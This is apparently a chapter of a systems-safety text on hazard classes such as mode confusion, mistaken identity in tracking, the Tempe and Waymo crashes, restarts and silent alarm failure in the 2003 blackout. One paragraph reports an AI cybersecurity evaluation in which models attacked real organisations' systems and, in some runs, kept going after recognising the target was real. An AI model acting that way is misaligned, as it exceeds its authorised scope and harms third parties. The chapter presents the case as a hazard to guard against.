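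- What triggers it, and can it happen when nobody has asked for it?
- What tells the operator about it? Does a new sign appear, or does an old one merely vanish?
- What else changes at the same moment, including things that the operator did not mean to change?
- Which controls now have a different effect, and which commands does the machine ignore?
- Who or what is in control during the change, and for how long?
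- If the new mode ends or fails, which mode follows, and how much of the work falls to the operator?
- Does every other machine that depends on the mode receive the change, and what does it do if the message is lost?
- Which safeguards stop working in the new mode?

The number of transitions grows quickly with the number of modes. Rare transitions may deserve more time than common ones, though a team will be tempted to skip them. Rushby cites a suggestion by Javaux and Polson that people unconsciously simplify their mental models by dropping the parts they seldom use. If so, operators are most likely to be wrong about backup, test and maintenance modes, where they may also forget to turn an automatic function back on. Designers also sometimes remove protections in these modes, as they did in the McCain's backup manual mode.

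## Mistaken identity

An identity hazard arises when a system acts on, or attaches information to, the wrong individual among several. Suppose the warehouse has two robots, numbered 14 and 41. Robot 14 is heading for a worker, and the supervisor sends the stop command to robot 41. The command is on time, its content is correct, and the supervisor knows which mode each robot is in, so the only error is the choice of robot.

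Jackson's "identities" concern arises when a machine can detect an event but not which individual took part in it. *A Tutorial on Software Development Problem Frames* (Jackson, 2006) describes it as "interacting with the wrong member of a set".

### The package router

Jackson's main example is a machine that sorts packages. A conveyor carries each package past a scanner, which reads its number and destination from a barcode. The package then slides down a branching set of pipes. A switch at each fork sends it left or right, and every branch ends in a bin for one destination. Sensors at the top and bottom of each pipe detect passing packages, and a computer sets the switches.

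To set a switch, the computer must identify the package that has just reached it. The sensor at the switch detects only that something has hit it. The computer received the barcode data when the package entered the router, but nothing links that data to the object now at the switch.

Jackson's solution is to keep a model of the router in the computer, with a queue for each pipe:

1. When the scanner reads a barcode, the computer adds that package to the tail of the queue for the top pipe.
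2. When something hits the sensor at the bottom of a pipe, the computer assumes that it is the package at the head of that pipe's queue.
3. The computer looks up the package's destination, sets the switch, and moves the package to the tail of the next pipe's queue.

The computer in Jackson's router infers each package's identity from the order in which packages entered a pipe, and never checks it. This relies on packages being unable to overtake one another, so that they leave each pipe in the order they entered. Jackson points out that if one package does overtake another, the computer's queues no longer match what is in the pipes.

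Suppose a package for York overtakes a package for Leeds in the top pipe. The York package hits the sensor first, but the Leeds package is at the head of the queue, so the computer sends the York package to Leeds. The Leeds package then goes to York. The router is supposed to display a message when a package lands in the wrong bin. But Jackson's design uses the same queues to identify packages at the bins, so the computer would record the Leeds package arriving at Leeds and display no message.

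A missing package does more damage. If someone pulls a jammed package out of the top pipe without telling the computer, its entry stays at the head of the queue, and every later package goes to the bin meant for the one before it until somebody corrects the queue. Jackson's tutorial mentions a similar event on a toll road, where a breakdown truck picks up a car that the system has recorded as being on the road. A second barcode scanner at each bin would catch both errors in the router because it would not depend on the queues.

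Jackson calls the unnamed package a "connection difficulty", in which the machine needs information it cannot get directly. He reserves "identities difficulty" for two other problems in the router. First, each sensor and switch is wired to a numbered port on the computer, and a signal at port 7 does not show which sensor sent it. Second, a barcode contains the name of a destination, but the computer cannot tell which bin that name refers to. His remedy for both is an explicit mapping, a stored table that links each port to a sensor or switch and each destination to a bin.

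All three problems belong in one hazard class because in each the machine relies on a record of which individual is which. A queue can go wrong at any moment while the router is running, whereas a table usually goes wrong when someone fills it in incorrectly or changes the wiring. In the tutorial, Jackson quotes Peter Ladkin's account of an Airbus A320 on which two wires between the captain's sidestick and one of the flight-control computers had been swapped during maintenance. Two checks of the work and the crew's test before take-off all failed to reveal the mistake.

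Many systems need several links to identify one person. In Jackson's example of an intensive-care unit, staff prescribe monitoring for a patient by name, a device such as a thermometer is attached to the patient, and the device sends its readings to a numbered register in the computer. An alarm is matched to the right patient only if all of these links are correct. The wire from the device to the register may stay in place for years, but the device can move to another patient at any time. Jackson mentions two children who swap their monitoring devices, and a patient who marries and changes her name.

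He also warns that formal descriptions can hide the problem. An engineer who writes "patient *i*" or "package *i*" in a specification gives every individual an unambiguous label, but the machine can use that label only if something in the real world lets it determine which individual is number *i*.

### Kinds of identity error

Identity errors take several forms, and each of them could occur in the warehouse.

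| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misdirected command | A command reaches the wrong individual | The supervisor stops robot 41 instead of robot 14 |
| Misattached data | Information about one individual goes into another's record | A brake fault on robot 14 appears under robot 41, so a technician repairs the wrong robot |
| Merging | The system treats two individuals as one | Two workers walk close together, the robot tracks them as one person, and one of them steps out into its path |
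| Splitting | The system treats one individual as two | The robot tracks a forklift and its long load as separate objects and plans a route between them |
| Lost continuity | The system fails to recognise an individual that it has already observed | A worker walks behind a shelf and reappears as a new person with no recorded speed or direction |

Misclassification is a different error, in which the system mistakes what kind of thing an object is rather than which individual it is. If the robot labels a kneeling worker as a box but tracks the "box" continuously, it can still work out how fast the box is moving and where it will be in a second. Another robot might correctly label two workers as people and then confuse one with the other. Better training examples might help with the first error but not necessarily with the second. Misclassification can also cause an identity error, as it did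 in the Tempe crash described below.

### Data association

A robot that watches people through a camera has the same problem as the package router. The camera produces a series of still images, called frames, and detection software draws a box around each person in each frame. The boxes don't identify the people inside them, so a second program, the tracker, has to match each box in a new frame to a track, which is the system's continuing record of one object. Engineers call this step data association.

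*FC-Track* (Ju, Zhao and Namiki, 2026) describes the most common approach to tracking objects in video. The software finds the objects in each frame independently, then matches them to existing tracks by movement, appearance or both. SORT, a well-known tracker, predicts where each tracked object will be in the next frame using a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from imperfect measurements. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm to match these predictions to the boxes around the objects detected in that frame.

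The matching is an assignment problem. The tracker gives each possible pair of track *i* and detection *j* a cost c(i, j), such as the squared distance between the predicted position and the detected one. It then chooses the one-to-one pairing p that makes the total cost as small as possible:

minimise c(1, p(1)) + c(2, p(2)) + … + c(n, p(n)).

Ten tracks and ten detections allow 3,628,800 pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the cheapest without trying them all.

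The result depends on how the tracker predicts movement. Suppose worker A starts at 0 metres and walks right at 1 metre per second, while worker B starts at 1 metre and walks left at the same speed. After 0.9 seconds they have passed each other, with A at 0.9 metres and B at 0.1 metres. A tracker that uses velocity predicts these positions, while one that ignores it predicts that A is still at 0 and B is still at 1.

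| | Cost of the right pairing | Cost of the swapped pairing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity ignored | (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 | (0.1 − 0)² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.02 | Swapped |
| Velocity used | (0.9 − 0.9)² + (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0 | (0.1 − 0.9)² + (0.9 − 0.1)² = 1.28 | Right |

The swap may be harmless if the robot treats all workers alike and uses only their positions. But a system that estimates speed from the swapped tracks will calculate that A moved 0.1 metres in 0.9 seconds, and that B moved the same distance in the opposite direction. It will therefore estimate that both are almost standing still, when each is walking at 1 metre per second. A robot that relies on this estimate could drive into the path of one of them.

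When objects move along a line, the pairing with the smallest total squared distance never needs to change their left-to-right order. A tracker that ignores velocity therefore relies on the same assumption as Jackson's queues, that nothing overtakes anything else, and it swaps the workers whenever they pass each other, even with a faster camera.

Using velocity replaces this assumption with another, that people keep walking the way they were going. Suppose A and B each turn back just before they meet, so that after 0.9 seconds they are at 0 and 1 metres again. The tracker that uses velocity predicts A at 0.9 and B at 0.1. The squared distances between predicted and actual positions now add up to 1.62 for the right pairing and 0.02 for the swapped one, so the tracker swaps the two identities. Appearance can help settle such cases, but not if both workers wear the same helmet and high-visibility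 jacket.

Appearance is least reliable when people overlap, because the box around one person then contains part of the other. Ju and colleagues' method stops updating a track's stored appearance once another track covers more than 30% of its box. If the overlap reaches 80%, the method treats the two tracks as a possible mix-up. In the next frame, it compares the new detection with both stored appearances and corrects the match if the detection looks much more like the other person.

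### Counting identity switches

Researchers test trackers on videos in which every person's true identity is known. *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (Inoue, Sato and colleagues, 2026) defines an identity switch as the tracker giving the same person a different track number. A count of identity switches therefore includes both swaps between two people and people who reappear under a new number, even though these are different kinds of error.

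One common score, MOTA (Multi-Object Tracking Accuracy), combines the number of switches with missed detections and false alarms:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + switches) / (true objects, added up over all frames).

Misses and false alarms usually far outnumber identity switches, so *Beyond the Image Plane* (2026) notes that the score depends more on detection than on long-term identity consistency. Another score, IDF1, measures whether detections have the correct identity over the whole video. *Understanding Identity Continuity in Thermal Video through Scene-Level Consistency* (2026) defines it as the harmonic mean of identity precision and identity recall. Identity precision is the share of the tracker's detections that have the right identity, and identity recall is the share of true appearances that the tracker identifies correctly.

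In an invented example of how far the scores can diverge, two people walk through a 1,000-frame video. The tracker detects both perfectly in every frame but swaps their ID numbers when they cross halfway through.

| | Switches | MOTA | IDF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers stay swapped until the end | 2 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| The numbers swap back after ten frames | 4 | 0.998 | 0.99 |

The tracker that corrects itself has twice as many identity switches and a slightly lower MOTA, although it is wrong for only ten frames. For a hazard analysis, the duration of an error generally matters more than the number of switches, because a longer error gives the robot more time to act on the wrong identity.

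Ju and colleagues make a similar argument about their own results. FC-Track made 837 identity switches on the test videos of MOT17, a standard benchmark with seven test videos of pedestrians (*AR-MOT*, 2026). It made 719 on MOT20, which shows denser crowds. The MOT17 count was similar to that of other trackers, and HOTA, a combined score for detection and association, rose only from 66.94 to 66.95. However, they report that only 29.55% of the switches were long-term, a much lower share than for existing trackers of the same type.

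That improvement is useful, but FC-Track processed only 0.6 frames per second on MOT20, even with a powerful graphics card. A warehouse robot travelling at 2 metres per second would cover more than 3 metres between frames, which is the stopping distance in the earlier example of a mover and an obstacle.

Inoue and colleagues studied what happens just before a switch. Their trackers carry a numerical description of each target from one frame to the next and update it with each new image. In the three frames before a switch, the description changed more sharply than usual, and its updates pointed more strongly towards the descriptions of other targets. In videos of dancers who look alike, when the track that took over was already active, it was among the five that overlapped most with the original 99.1% of the time. Subtracting part of the shift towards nearby targets raised HOTA by an average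 of 0.38 points across nine tests. The gain is small, but the study suggests that overlap is a good warning sign. A robot could slow down whenever two tracks overlap heavily.

Test results also depend on how the camera moves. *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026) compared 11 trackers on drone footage and older benchmarks, and attributed frequent identity switches and broken tracks on the drone footage to extreme changes of viewpoint. A team whose robot carries its own camera should therefore not rely on switch counts from smoother footage.

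### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo running Uber's own driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel. According to the NTSB, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly predicted her path.

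The software predicted an object's path from its label and its past positions. The label supplied a likely goal. For example, the software generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. If an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and predicted its path as if the object were new.

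The woman's label changed repeatedly.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
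| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It was designed to then hold back braking for one second, so that it could check that the danger was real or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay out of concern about false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and started a planned gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

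The early detections should have left enough time to stop. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, with the braking building up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. The car would cover about 26 metres in the 1.4 seconds before braking reached full strength, then another 16 metres before it stopped. At 20 metres per second, a car covers those 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so the software had to start braking 2.1 seconds before the car would reach the woman. It had detected her about three and a half seconds before that.

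The crash involved both misclassification and an identity error. The software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software also discarded the record of her movement each time it changed her label, although a series of positions across the road is evidence that something is crossing it, whether it is a bicycle, a vehicle or a person. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed.

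It is less certain that this change alone would have saved her. When the label briefly stayed the same, the software used the history built up since the last change and still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. That history was very short, and a longer one might have outweighed the assumed goal, but the recorded data are not enough to tell.

The operator was also supposed to prevent such a crash. She was streaming a television programme, according to her phone records, and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the impact. The NTSB criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for removing the second operator from its test cars. Volvo's emergency braking system was switched off while Uber's software was driving. In a simulation by Volvo that assumed ideal sensors, the braking system avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations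 of her movement.

### Parts and wholes

Identity errors can also arise when it isn't clear what counts as one object. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was at an angle, partly in the central turning lane and partly in the taxi's lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Neither taxi had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

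Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the software to mispredict the pickup's movement. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) adds that the pickup's rearmost wheels were turned sharply, so it did not follow directly behind the tow truck. Waymo had updated the software in all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024, before filing the recall.

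For prediction, a towed vehicle is both a separate object and part of a larger one. The pickup had its own shape, orientation and position in the road, but the tow truck determined where it went. A tracker that treats the pair as two independent vehicles may predict that the pickup will drive off in the direction it is facing, while one that treats them as a single vehicle may predict that the pickup will fall into line behind the tow truck. Either prediction would have been wrong in Phoenix, even with both trucks correctly labelled.

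Waymo has not explained which of these errors its software made, if either. The recall report's section on the cause is marked "not reported", and the summary by the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA (2024), mentions only inaccurate prediction of a towed vehicle's movement. The case is therefore good evidence that towed vehicles need their own question in a hazard analysis, but weaker evidence of a merging or splitting error. The second collision also shows that cars running the same software can repeat a mistake within minutes, which a risk estimate would not account for if it treated each car's errors as independent.

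The same problem occurs in the warehouse whenever a robot pulls a trailer, a worker pushes a trolley, or two people carry a long pipe between them. A robot that tracks the two people perfectly might still try to drive between them.

### The pattern written out

Here is the identity hazard in the five-part form, starting with the first four parts.

| Part | Mistaken identity |
|---|---|
| Structure | A machine deals with several individuals and cannot directly identify each one whenever it needs to, so it relies on a record that links signals, commands or tracks to individuals |
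| Roles | Individuals, identifier (such as a name, port or track number), record, event or command, whoever or whatever updates the record, and the person at risk |
| Deviation | The record links something to the wrong individual, merges two individuals, splits one, or loses an individual's history |
| Conditions for harm | The individuals need different treatment, or the machine uses their history to predict what they will do; the resulting action or inaction can injure someone; nobody and nothing corrects the error in time |

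The analyst then asks the following questions:

- What does the machine detect directly, and what does it infer?
- What assumption does the inference depend on, and what could make it false?
- Which links can change while the system is running, and who or what updates them?
- What happens to the record when an individual disappears, returns or becomes attached to another?
- What information does the machine discard when it gives an object a new label or number?
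- Does any check on the identity use the same record that might be wrong?
- How long can an error last before someone notices it?

The question about checks is easy to overlook. In the package router, the error message depends on the same queues as the switches, so a team could test the message, find that it works, and still not learn that one package had overtaken another.

### Wrong target or wrong mode?

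Some incidents fit more than one pattern. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests in which the company's AI models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left them connected. In one of the tests, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. That incident could be classed as an identity hazard, because the models acted on the wrong target, or as a mode hazard, because they treated a live system as a test.

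One way to tell a mode hazard from an identity hazard is to ask which correction would have stopped the harm. In one incident, the model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, which suggests a mode hazard. In the incident with the shared name, the model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real but carried on, and in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The three incidents seem to be mainly mode hazards, though the one with the shared name also involved an identity hazard. A team planning such a test should therefore check that the environment is isolated and that no fictional target shares its name with a real organisation.

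## Start-up, outdated information, conflicting control and silent failure

Jackson's concerns also include failures that can endanger people when a machine starts or restarts, when a command damages equipment, when a part doesn't behave as the designer assumed, or when two functions control the same thing. Researchers have identified more kinds of failure by studying accidents, including the North American blackout of 2003.

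### Start-up

An initialisation hazard arises when a machine starts in a state that does not match its surroundings. Suppose a technician switches off the warehouse robot, pushes it ten metres down the aisle and switches it on again. If the software starts from the robot's last recorded position, every position it calculates will be ten metres out.

Jackson warns that formal specifications can hide this problem. By convention, a specified system starts in whatever initial state the engineer wrote down, but "deeming is not the same as doing". A programmer can empty the package router's software queues with a line of code, but the packages will still be in the pipes.

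If the designer cannot control the relevant part of the world, someone has to set the machine to match it. A library, for example, has to enter its existing loans into a new database. If the designer does have control, they can require a fixed starting state instead. The router's queues start out empty, so its operators must stop the conveyor and wait until every package inside has reached a bin. Jackson considers that instruction as much a part of software development as the program.

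Restarts are often riskier than first starts because they can happen in the middle of a job. A restart appears to have caused a friendly-fire bombing north of Kandahar, Afghanistan, on 5 December 2001, when an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on a position held by US Special Forces and their Afghan allies. The wounded included Hamid Karzai, who was named interim leader that day.

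The fullest account is Loeb's Washington Post report, *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (2002). An Air Force controller on the ground used a GPS receiver to calculate the position of a Taliban outpost. He had already given the position to a Navy jet in minutes and seconds, but the B-52's crew needed decimal degrees, so he did a second calculation. He had just recorded the result when the receiver's battery died. After he replaced the battery, the receiver restarted showing its own location, and he gave those coordinates to the bomber.

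The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* (2002) also reports that the airman did not re-enter the target after the battery change. Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002) only repeats the Post's story. Both American newspapers relied on unnamed defence officials while the military was still investigating. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, said in an interview for Frontline's *friendly fire* that he suspected bad coordinates but wasn't sure. The battery explanation is therefore credible but unconfirmed. The death toll is also disputed. Pentagon officials announced three American and five Afghan deaths that day, according to the *Defense Department Report, December 5*, while the Los Angeles Times later put the Afghan dead at about 25.

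If the newspapers are right, the receiver worked as designed. The coordinates on the display were accurate, but after the battery change they gave the position of the man holding the receiver instead of the target's. The Post's source called this a training problem. It is also a design problem, because the receiver could have restarted with a blank target field or a label stating whose position it was showing.

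A machine can also restart without checking for a fault it has already recorded. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave its pilot contradictory warnings that it was going too fast and that it was about to stall. The pilot returned safely to Perth. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) traces the incident to a failed accelerometer. The unit that processed the accelerometer's readings had stored the failure in memory but, because of a software flaw, did not recheck the accelerometer after the power went off and on again.

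### Breakage and reliability

The breakage concern covers commands that damage the equipment a machine controls. Jackson's examples include reversing a lift's motor while it is running and shifting a car into low gear at more than 50 mph. A specification of the software alone can forbid such commands but can't describe what happens if one is sent anyway, so the engineer also has to describe the equipment, including its broken state. Jackson advises assuming that broken equipment may do anything.

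Breakage matters most in a hazard analysis when the broken part was protecting someone. If the warehouse robot uses its motor to brake, and a sudden reversal at full speed strips a gear between the motor and the wheels, the robot can no longer brake. An analyst shouldn't assume that it will stop safely.

The reliability concern is broader, and arises whenever a design depends on parts or people that may not behave as the designer assumed. Jackson recommends handling likely failures in a separate "audit" function, so that the main function can stay simple. An audit function for the robot might compare the robot's speed with its brake commands. Braking at 1 metre per second squared should slow it from 2 metres per second to 1 in one second. If it is still travelling at 1.5 after that second, either the brakes are weak or the floor is slippery, and the robot should lower its top speed until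 someone finds out which.

How far a designer can trust users to behave correctly depends on who they are. Jackson suggests that a designer can base the main function on the assumption that an airline pilot will behave correctly, and deal with rare mistakes separately. Cash machine users may do anything physically possible, so the main design has to allow for all of it.

Trained staff can still fail at dull tasks. Software at an air traffic control centre in Palmdale, California, contained a timer that shut the system down when it reached zero. According to the National Research Council, the US aviation regulator knew about the fault and ordered a restart every 30 days until it could install a fix, but the staff did not follow the order. On 14 September 2004 the centre lost voice contact with the aircraft it was directing, and the backup system failed within a minute of taking over. At least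 five times, aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

### Conflicting control

A conflict arises when two functions issue incompatible commands to the same equipment. Suppose one function stops a warehouse robot for people and another prevents it from stopping under a fire door. Each may pass all its own tests, but if someone steps out just beyond the door while the robot is under it, the robot cannot carry out both commands.

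Jackson proposes ranking the requirements by precedence. In a radiotherapy machine, the dose limit must override everything else, even when another part of the software contains errors. The ranking has to appear in the description of how the functions combine, because neither function's own specification mentions the other. If a team divides the work by function, nobody may be responsible for the ranking.

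The rule that decides which function prevails can itself fail. In February 2005, a fuel-management computer developed a fault on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. A working backup was available, but the National Research Council reports that faulty logic left the failing computer in control. One engine lost power and another began to fluctuate before the crew landed in Amsterdam.

Functions can also interfere with each other through shared data. For example, the robot might store its current zone and speed limit in one record, which one function updates as the robot leaves a main aisle for the packing area. If another function reads the record after the zone has changed but before the limit has, it gets the packing area with the main aisle's limit of 2 metres per second. Programmers prevent this with mutual exclusion, which lets only one function use the record at a time.

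Mutual exclusion does not solve synchronisation problems, in which every record is complete but a change takes effect at a bad moment. In Jackson's example, an official can replace the timetable for a set of traffic lights. Suppose the old timetable gives north-south traffic a green light for the first 30 seconds of each minute, and the new one gives it to east-west traffic. Each is safe on its own. But if the controller changes timetables 20 seconds into the minute, east-west traffic gets a green light while cars from the north are still entering the junction.

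These classes lead to different questions for the designer.

| Class | Structure that gives rise to it | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | A machine keeps a record of something that can change while the machine is off | What may have changed? What does the machine show or assume after losing power, and could someone mistake it for what was there before? Who brings the world to the required starting state? |
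| Breakage | A machine can give commands that its equipment cannot withstand | Which commands do damage, and in which states? Whom did the broken part protect? |
| Reliability | A design depends on a part or person behaving in a certain way | What would reveal that the assumption is false? What happens then? |
| Conflict | Two functions, or a function and a person, command the same equipment | Can both be right and still disagree? Which prevails, and what if the part that decides is faulty? |
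| Interference | One function reads data that another changes | Can it read a half-finished change? |
| Synchronisation | One set of rules replaces another while the system is running | Is the changeover safe at every moment at which it could happen? |

### The 2003 blackout

A power cut that began at around 16:00 on 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the American Midwest and Northeast and in Ontario. In *Are Your Lights Off?* (2009), Tun, Jackson and colleagues used Jackson's problem classes to find out how software had contributed. Working from the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), they concentrated on two software-related failures and set aside other causes, such as overgrown trees and poor training.

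One failure was at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw the reliability of the region's grid. Its state estimator combined measurements with a mathematical model to produce a consistent picture of the network. Another program, real-time contingency analysis, used that picture to check whether the grid could withstand losing more lines or power stations.

At about 12:15 the state estimator produced a result with a large mismatch. To investigate, an analyst turned off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes. He fixed the problem, forgot to turn the trigger back on, and went to lunch. Nobody noticed until about 14:40, by which time the estimator could have missed up to 29 scheduled runs.

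Turning the trigger back on did not help, because the estimator again produced a large mismatch. A line in a neighbouring area had touched a tree at 14:02 and gone out of service. State estimators cannot reach a good solution with wrong data on which lines are in service, which is probably what happened here. MISO's tools were effectively out of service until 16:04. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, had given a shorter period, most of the time between 12:37 and 15:34. On the final timeline, the forgotten trigger accounts for at most two hours and 25 minutes of the nearly four hours the tools were out.

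The other failure was at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose operators relied on alarms to learn of changes on the grid. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program stalled while processing an event. New data queued up unprocessed, and no more alarms reached the control room. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well.

The rest of that afternoon shows how many clues a control room can miss.

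| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:27 | A major line trips and reconnects, with no alarm |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility telephones to ask about that line; FirstEnergy has no record of the trip |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and its programs move to a backup, including the stalled alarm program |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | Another major line trips, leaving the system unable to survive some further losses without dangerous overloads |
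| 15:08 | Technical staff restart the main server; its diagnostics show every process running, but the alarms remain frozen |

Both server failures automatically paged the technical staff, but the staff did not tell the operators about the failures or ask them after the restart whether the alarms were working. The control room's paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed. Most of FirstEnergy's grid data remained accurate, so the operators could have checked it by hand if they had known they needed to. Instead, they relied on outdated information and dismissed warnings from better-informed callers.

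### Four new concerns

Tun and colleagues first matched each part of the story to one of Jackson's problem classes. The estimator's trigger belonged to "commanded behaviour", in which a machine controls something as an operator directs. The trigger itself worked, since it stopped when the analyst told it to. The design failed because it relied on him always giving the right commands, including the one to start again. Formally, this is the same kind of failure as the warehouse robot's collision on a wet floor.

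They derived two concerns from the trigger, one from the contingency analysis and one from the alarms.

| Concern | Where it arises | Questions | Requirement it could have produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A person can override an automatic function | Who or what needs a reminder of the override? How long should it last, and what happens when the time runs out? | While the estimator is stopped, the system reminds the operator of this and of how long it has been stopped; it also reminds the engineer when maintenance ends |
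| System precedence | A machine obeys an operator's commands | Should the machine ever ignore a command or take over? | The system turns the trigger back on when maintenance appears to be finished |
| Outdated information | A display or analysis depends on a stored model of the world | Can the program detect that the model is out of date? What should it do? | The model carries the time of its last successful update, and the program alerts the operator if that is more than 30 minutes ago |
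| Silent failure | People rely on a system to report trouble | What happens if that system fails without a sign? Can anything detect the failure? | A separate monitor raises its own alarm when the alarm system appears to have failed |

The 30-minute limit is only an illustration, but a designer can work out a suitable one. If a quantity can change at a rate of at most r, and a decision remains safe with an error of up to e, then the information is too old when its age exceeds

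e/r.

A worker walks at up to 1.5 metres per second. If a warehouse robot can tolerate an error of 3 metres in the worker's position, it cannot safely use a position more than 2 seconds old. Power grids are harder because a line can go out of service in an instant, so there is no useful maximum rate of change. The age limit for grid data has to depend on how quickly operators must respond to the loss of a line.

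The silent-failure requirement has a simple logical form. The alarm system should satisfy

danger detected ⇔ alert raised,

and Tun and colleagues' monitor compares the two sides:

(danger detected and no alert raised) ⇔ second alert raised.

A real monitor also needs a time limit, because every alert takes a moment to arrive. This version also does nothing until danger appears, so an alarm system that fails on a quiet night could stay broken until the first emergency. A regular signal from the alarm program, known as a heartbeat, would reveal the failure sooner. But a heartbeat that only confirms the program is running would have missed FirstEnergy's problem, because the company's diagnostics showed the frozen program as running. A better check would send a test event through the whole alarm system and check that the resulting alert arrives.

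The monitor must also keep working through any fault that stops the alarms. At FirstEnergy, the backup server took over the stalled program, so it was not an independent safeguard. Tun and colleagues cite the British fire alarm standard, BS 5839, which requires a second, independent power source and an alarm when the system switches to it.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets American grid standards, now similarly requires a monitor that notifies system operators when the alarm processor fails. Notifying the operators matters because at FirstEnergy the automatic messages went only to technical staff. *TOP-010-1(i)* applies the requirement to organisations that run parts of the grid, and *IRO-018-1(i)* applies it to reliability coordinators, the role that MISO had in 2003. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) adds that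 a stalled alarm processor must not cause the monitor to fail too.

### How an investigation adds to a catalogue

The official investigators had already noted that FirstEnergy's alarm system could not report its own failure. Tun and colleagues described in general terms where else the same omission could occur. They attached each concern to a type of problem or part, so that developers who later work on something of that type will find it. For example, an engineer designing a patient monitor has reason to look up "systems that people rely on to report trouble", but not to read about power lines in Ohio.

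They contrast this with the lessons that Leveson and Turner drew from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Two of the lessons were that documentation should not be an afterthought and that designs should be simple. This is good advice, but it applies to every project and doesn't help an engineer decide where to look for hazards.

An investigator should also check whether an existing entry already covers the failure. Tun and colleagues describe reminder as a special case of the reliability of people, and outdated information is close to a problem Jackson described in 2000, that a computer's model of the world always lags behind events. A special case is worth adding if it leads designers to ask a question that the general case does not. A design team would probably have no useful answer to "Is the operator reliable?", but it would have to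 answer "How long should this override last?" with a number. But a catalogue that gained four entries from every accident would soon be too long to use, so its editors would have to merge entries as well as add them.

### The hindsight objection

The obvious criticism is that anyone can name a new concern after an accident, such as a "lunch concern" because the analyst went to lunch. The blackout study is open to this criticism because its authors knew the outcome before they began. Jackson was also one of them, so the study is not an independent test of his method. They write that the requirements could have prevented the failures, but no design team tried the questions before the event.

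A concern about lunch is easy to reject because it describes what one man did rather than how the system was built. The trigger would still have been off if he had gone to a meeting instead. A useful concern should apply to a structure that an engineer can recognise in a design before anything goes wrong, and fit cases other than the one that inspired it.

Silent failure best meets this standard. The 2002 edition of the fire-alarm standard predates the blackout, so hindsight about FirstEnergy can't have shaped it. The concern about reminders also applies to the Palmdale shutdown, where safety depended on people remembering to restart a computer every 30 days. This is weaker support because it also relies on hindsight about a known accident, but it shows that the concern is not specific to power grids.

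System precedence is the least convincing of the four as a source of requirements. The software would have to infer that maintenance was over, and it might be wrong. A mistake by the state estimator would do little harm, because an unwanted run produces only a bad calculation. But if the warehouse robot turned its own motor back on because a technician had been still for five minutes, it could crush the technician's hand. It is still worth asking about both systems whether a machine should ever overrule a person, but a catalogue should record the question and leave each design team to write its own requirement.

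## Errors of learned perception and decision components

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. For example, a training program adjusts the numbers inside the warehouse robot's person detector until its answers for thousands of labelled images mostly match the labels. Other learned components predict where a person will walk next or choose a manoeuvre. Like any software, learned components can produce late, missing or wrong output, but the usual failure classes are harder to apply to them.

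### Why the older classes fit badly

When a detector misses a worker, an engineer can't trace the mistake to a queue or a line of code, as they could if the package router sent a package to the wrong bin. The detector's output depends on millions of numbers, none of which is wrong by itself, and it might correctly detect the same worker in a slightly different image.

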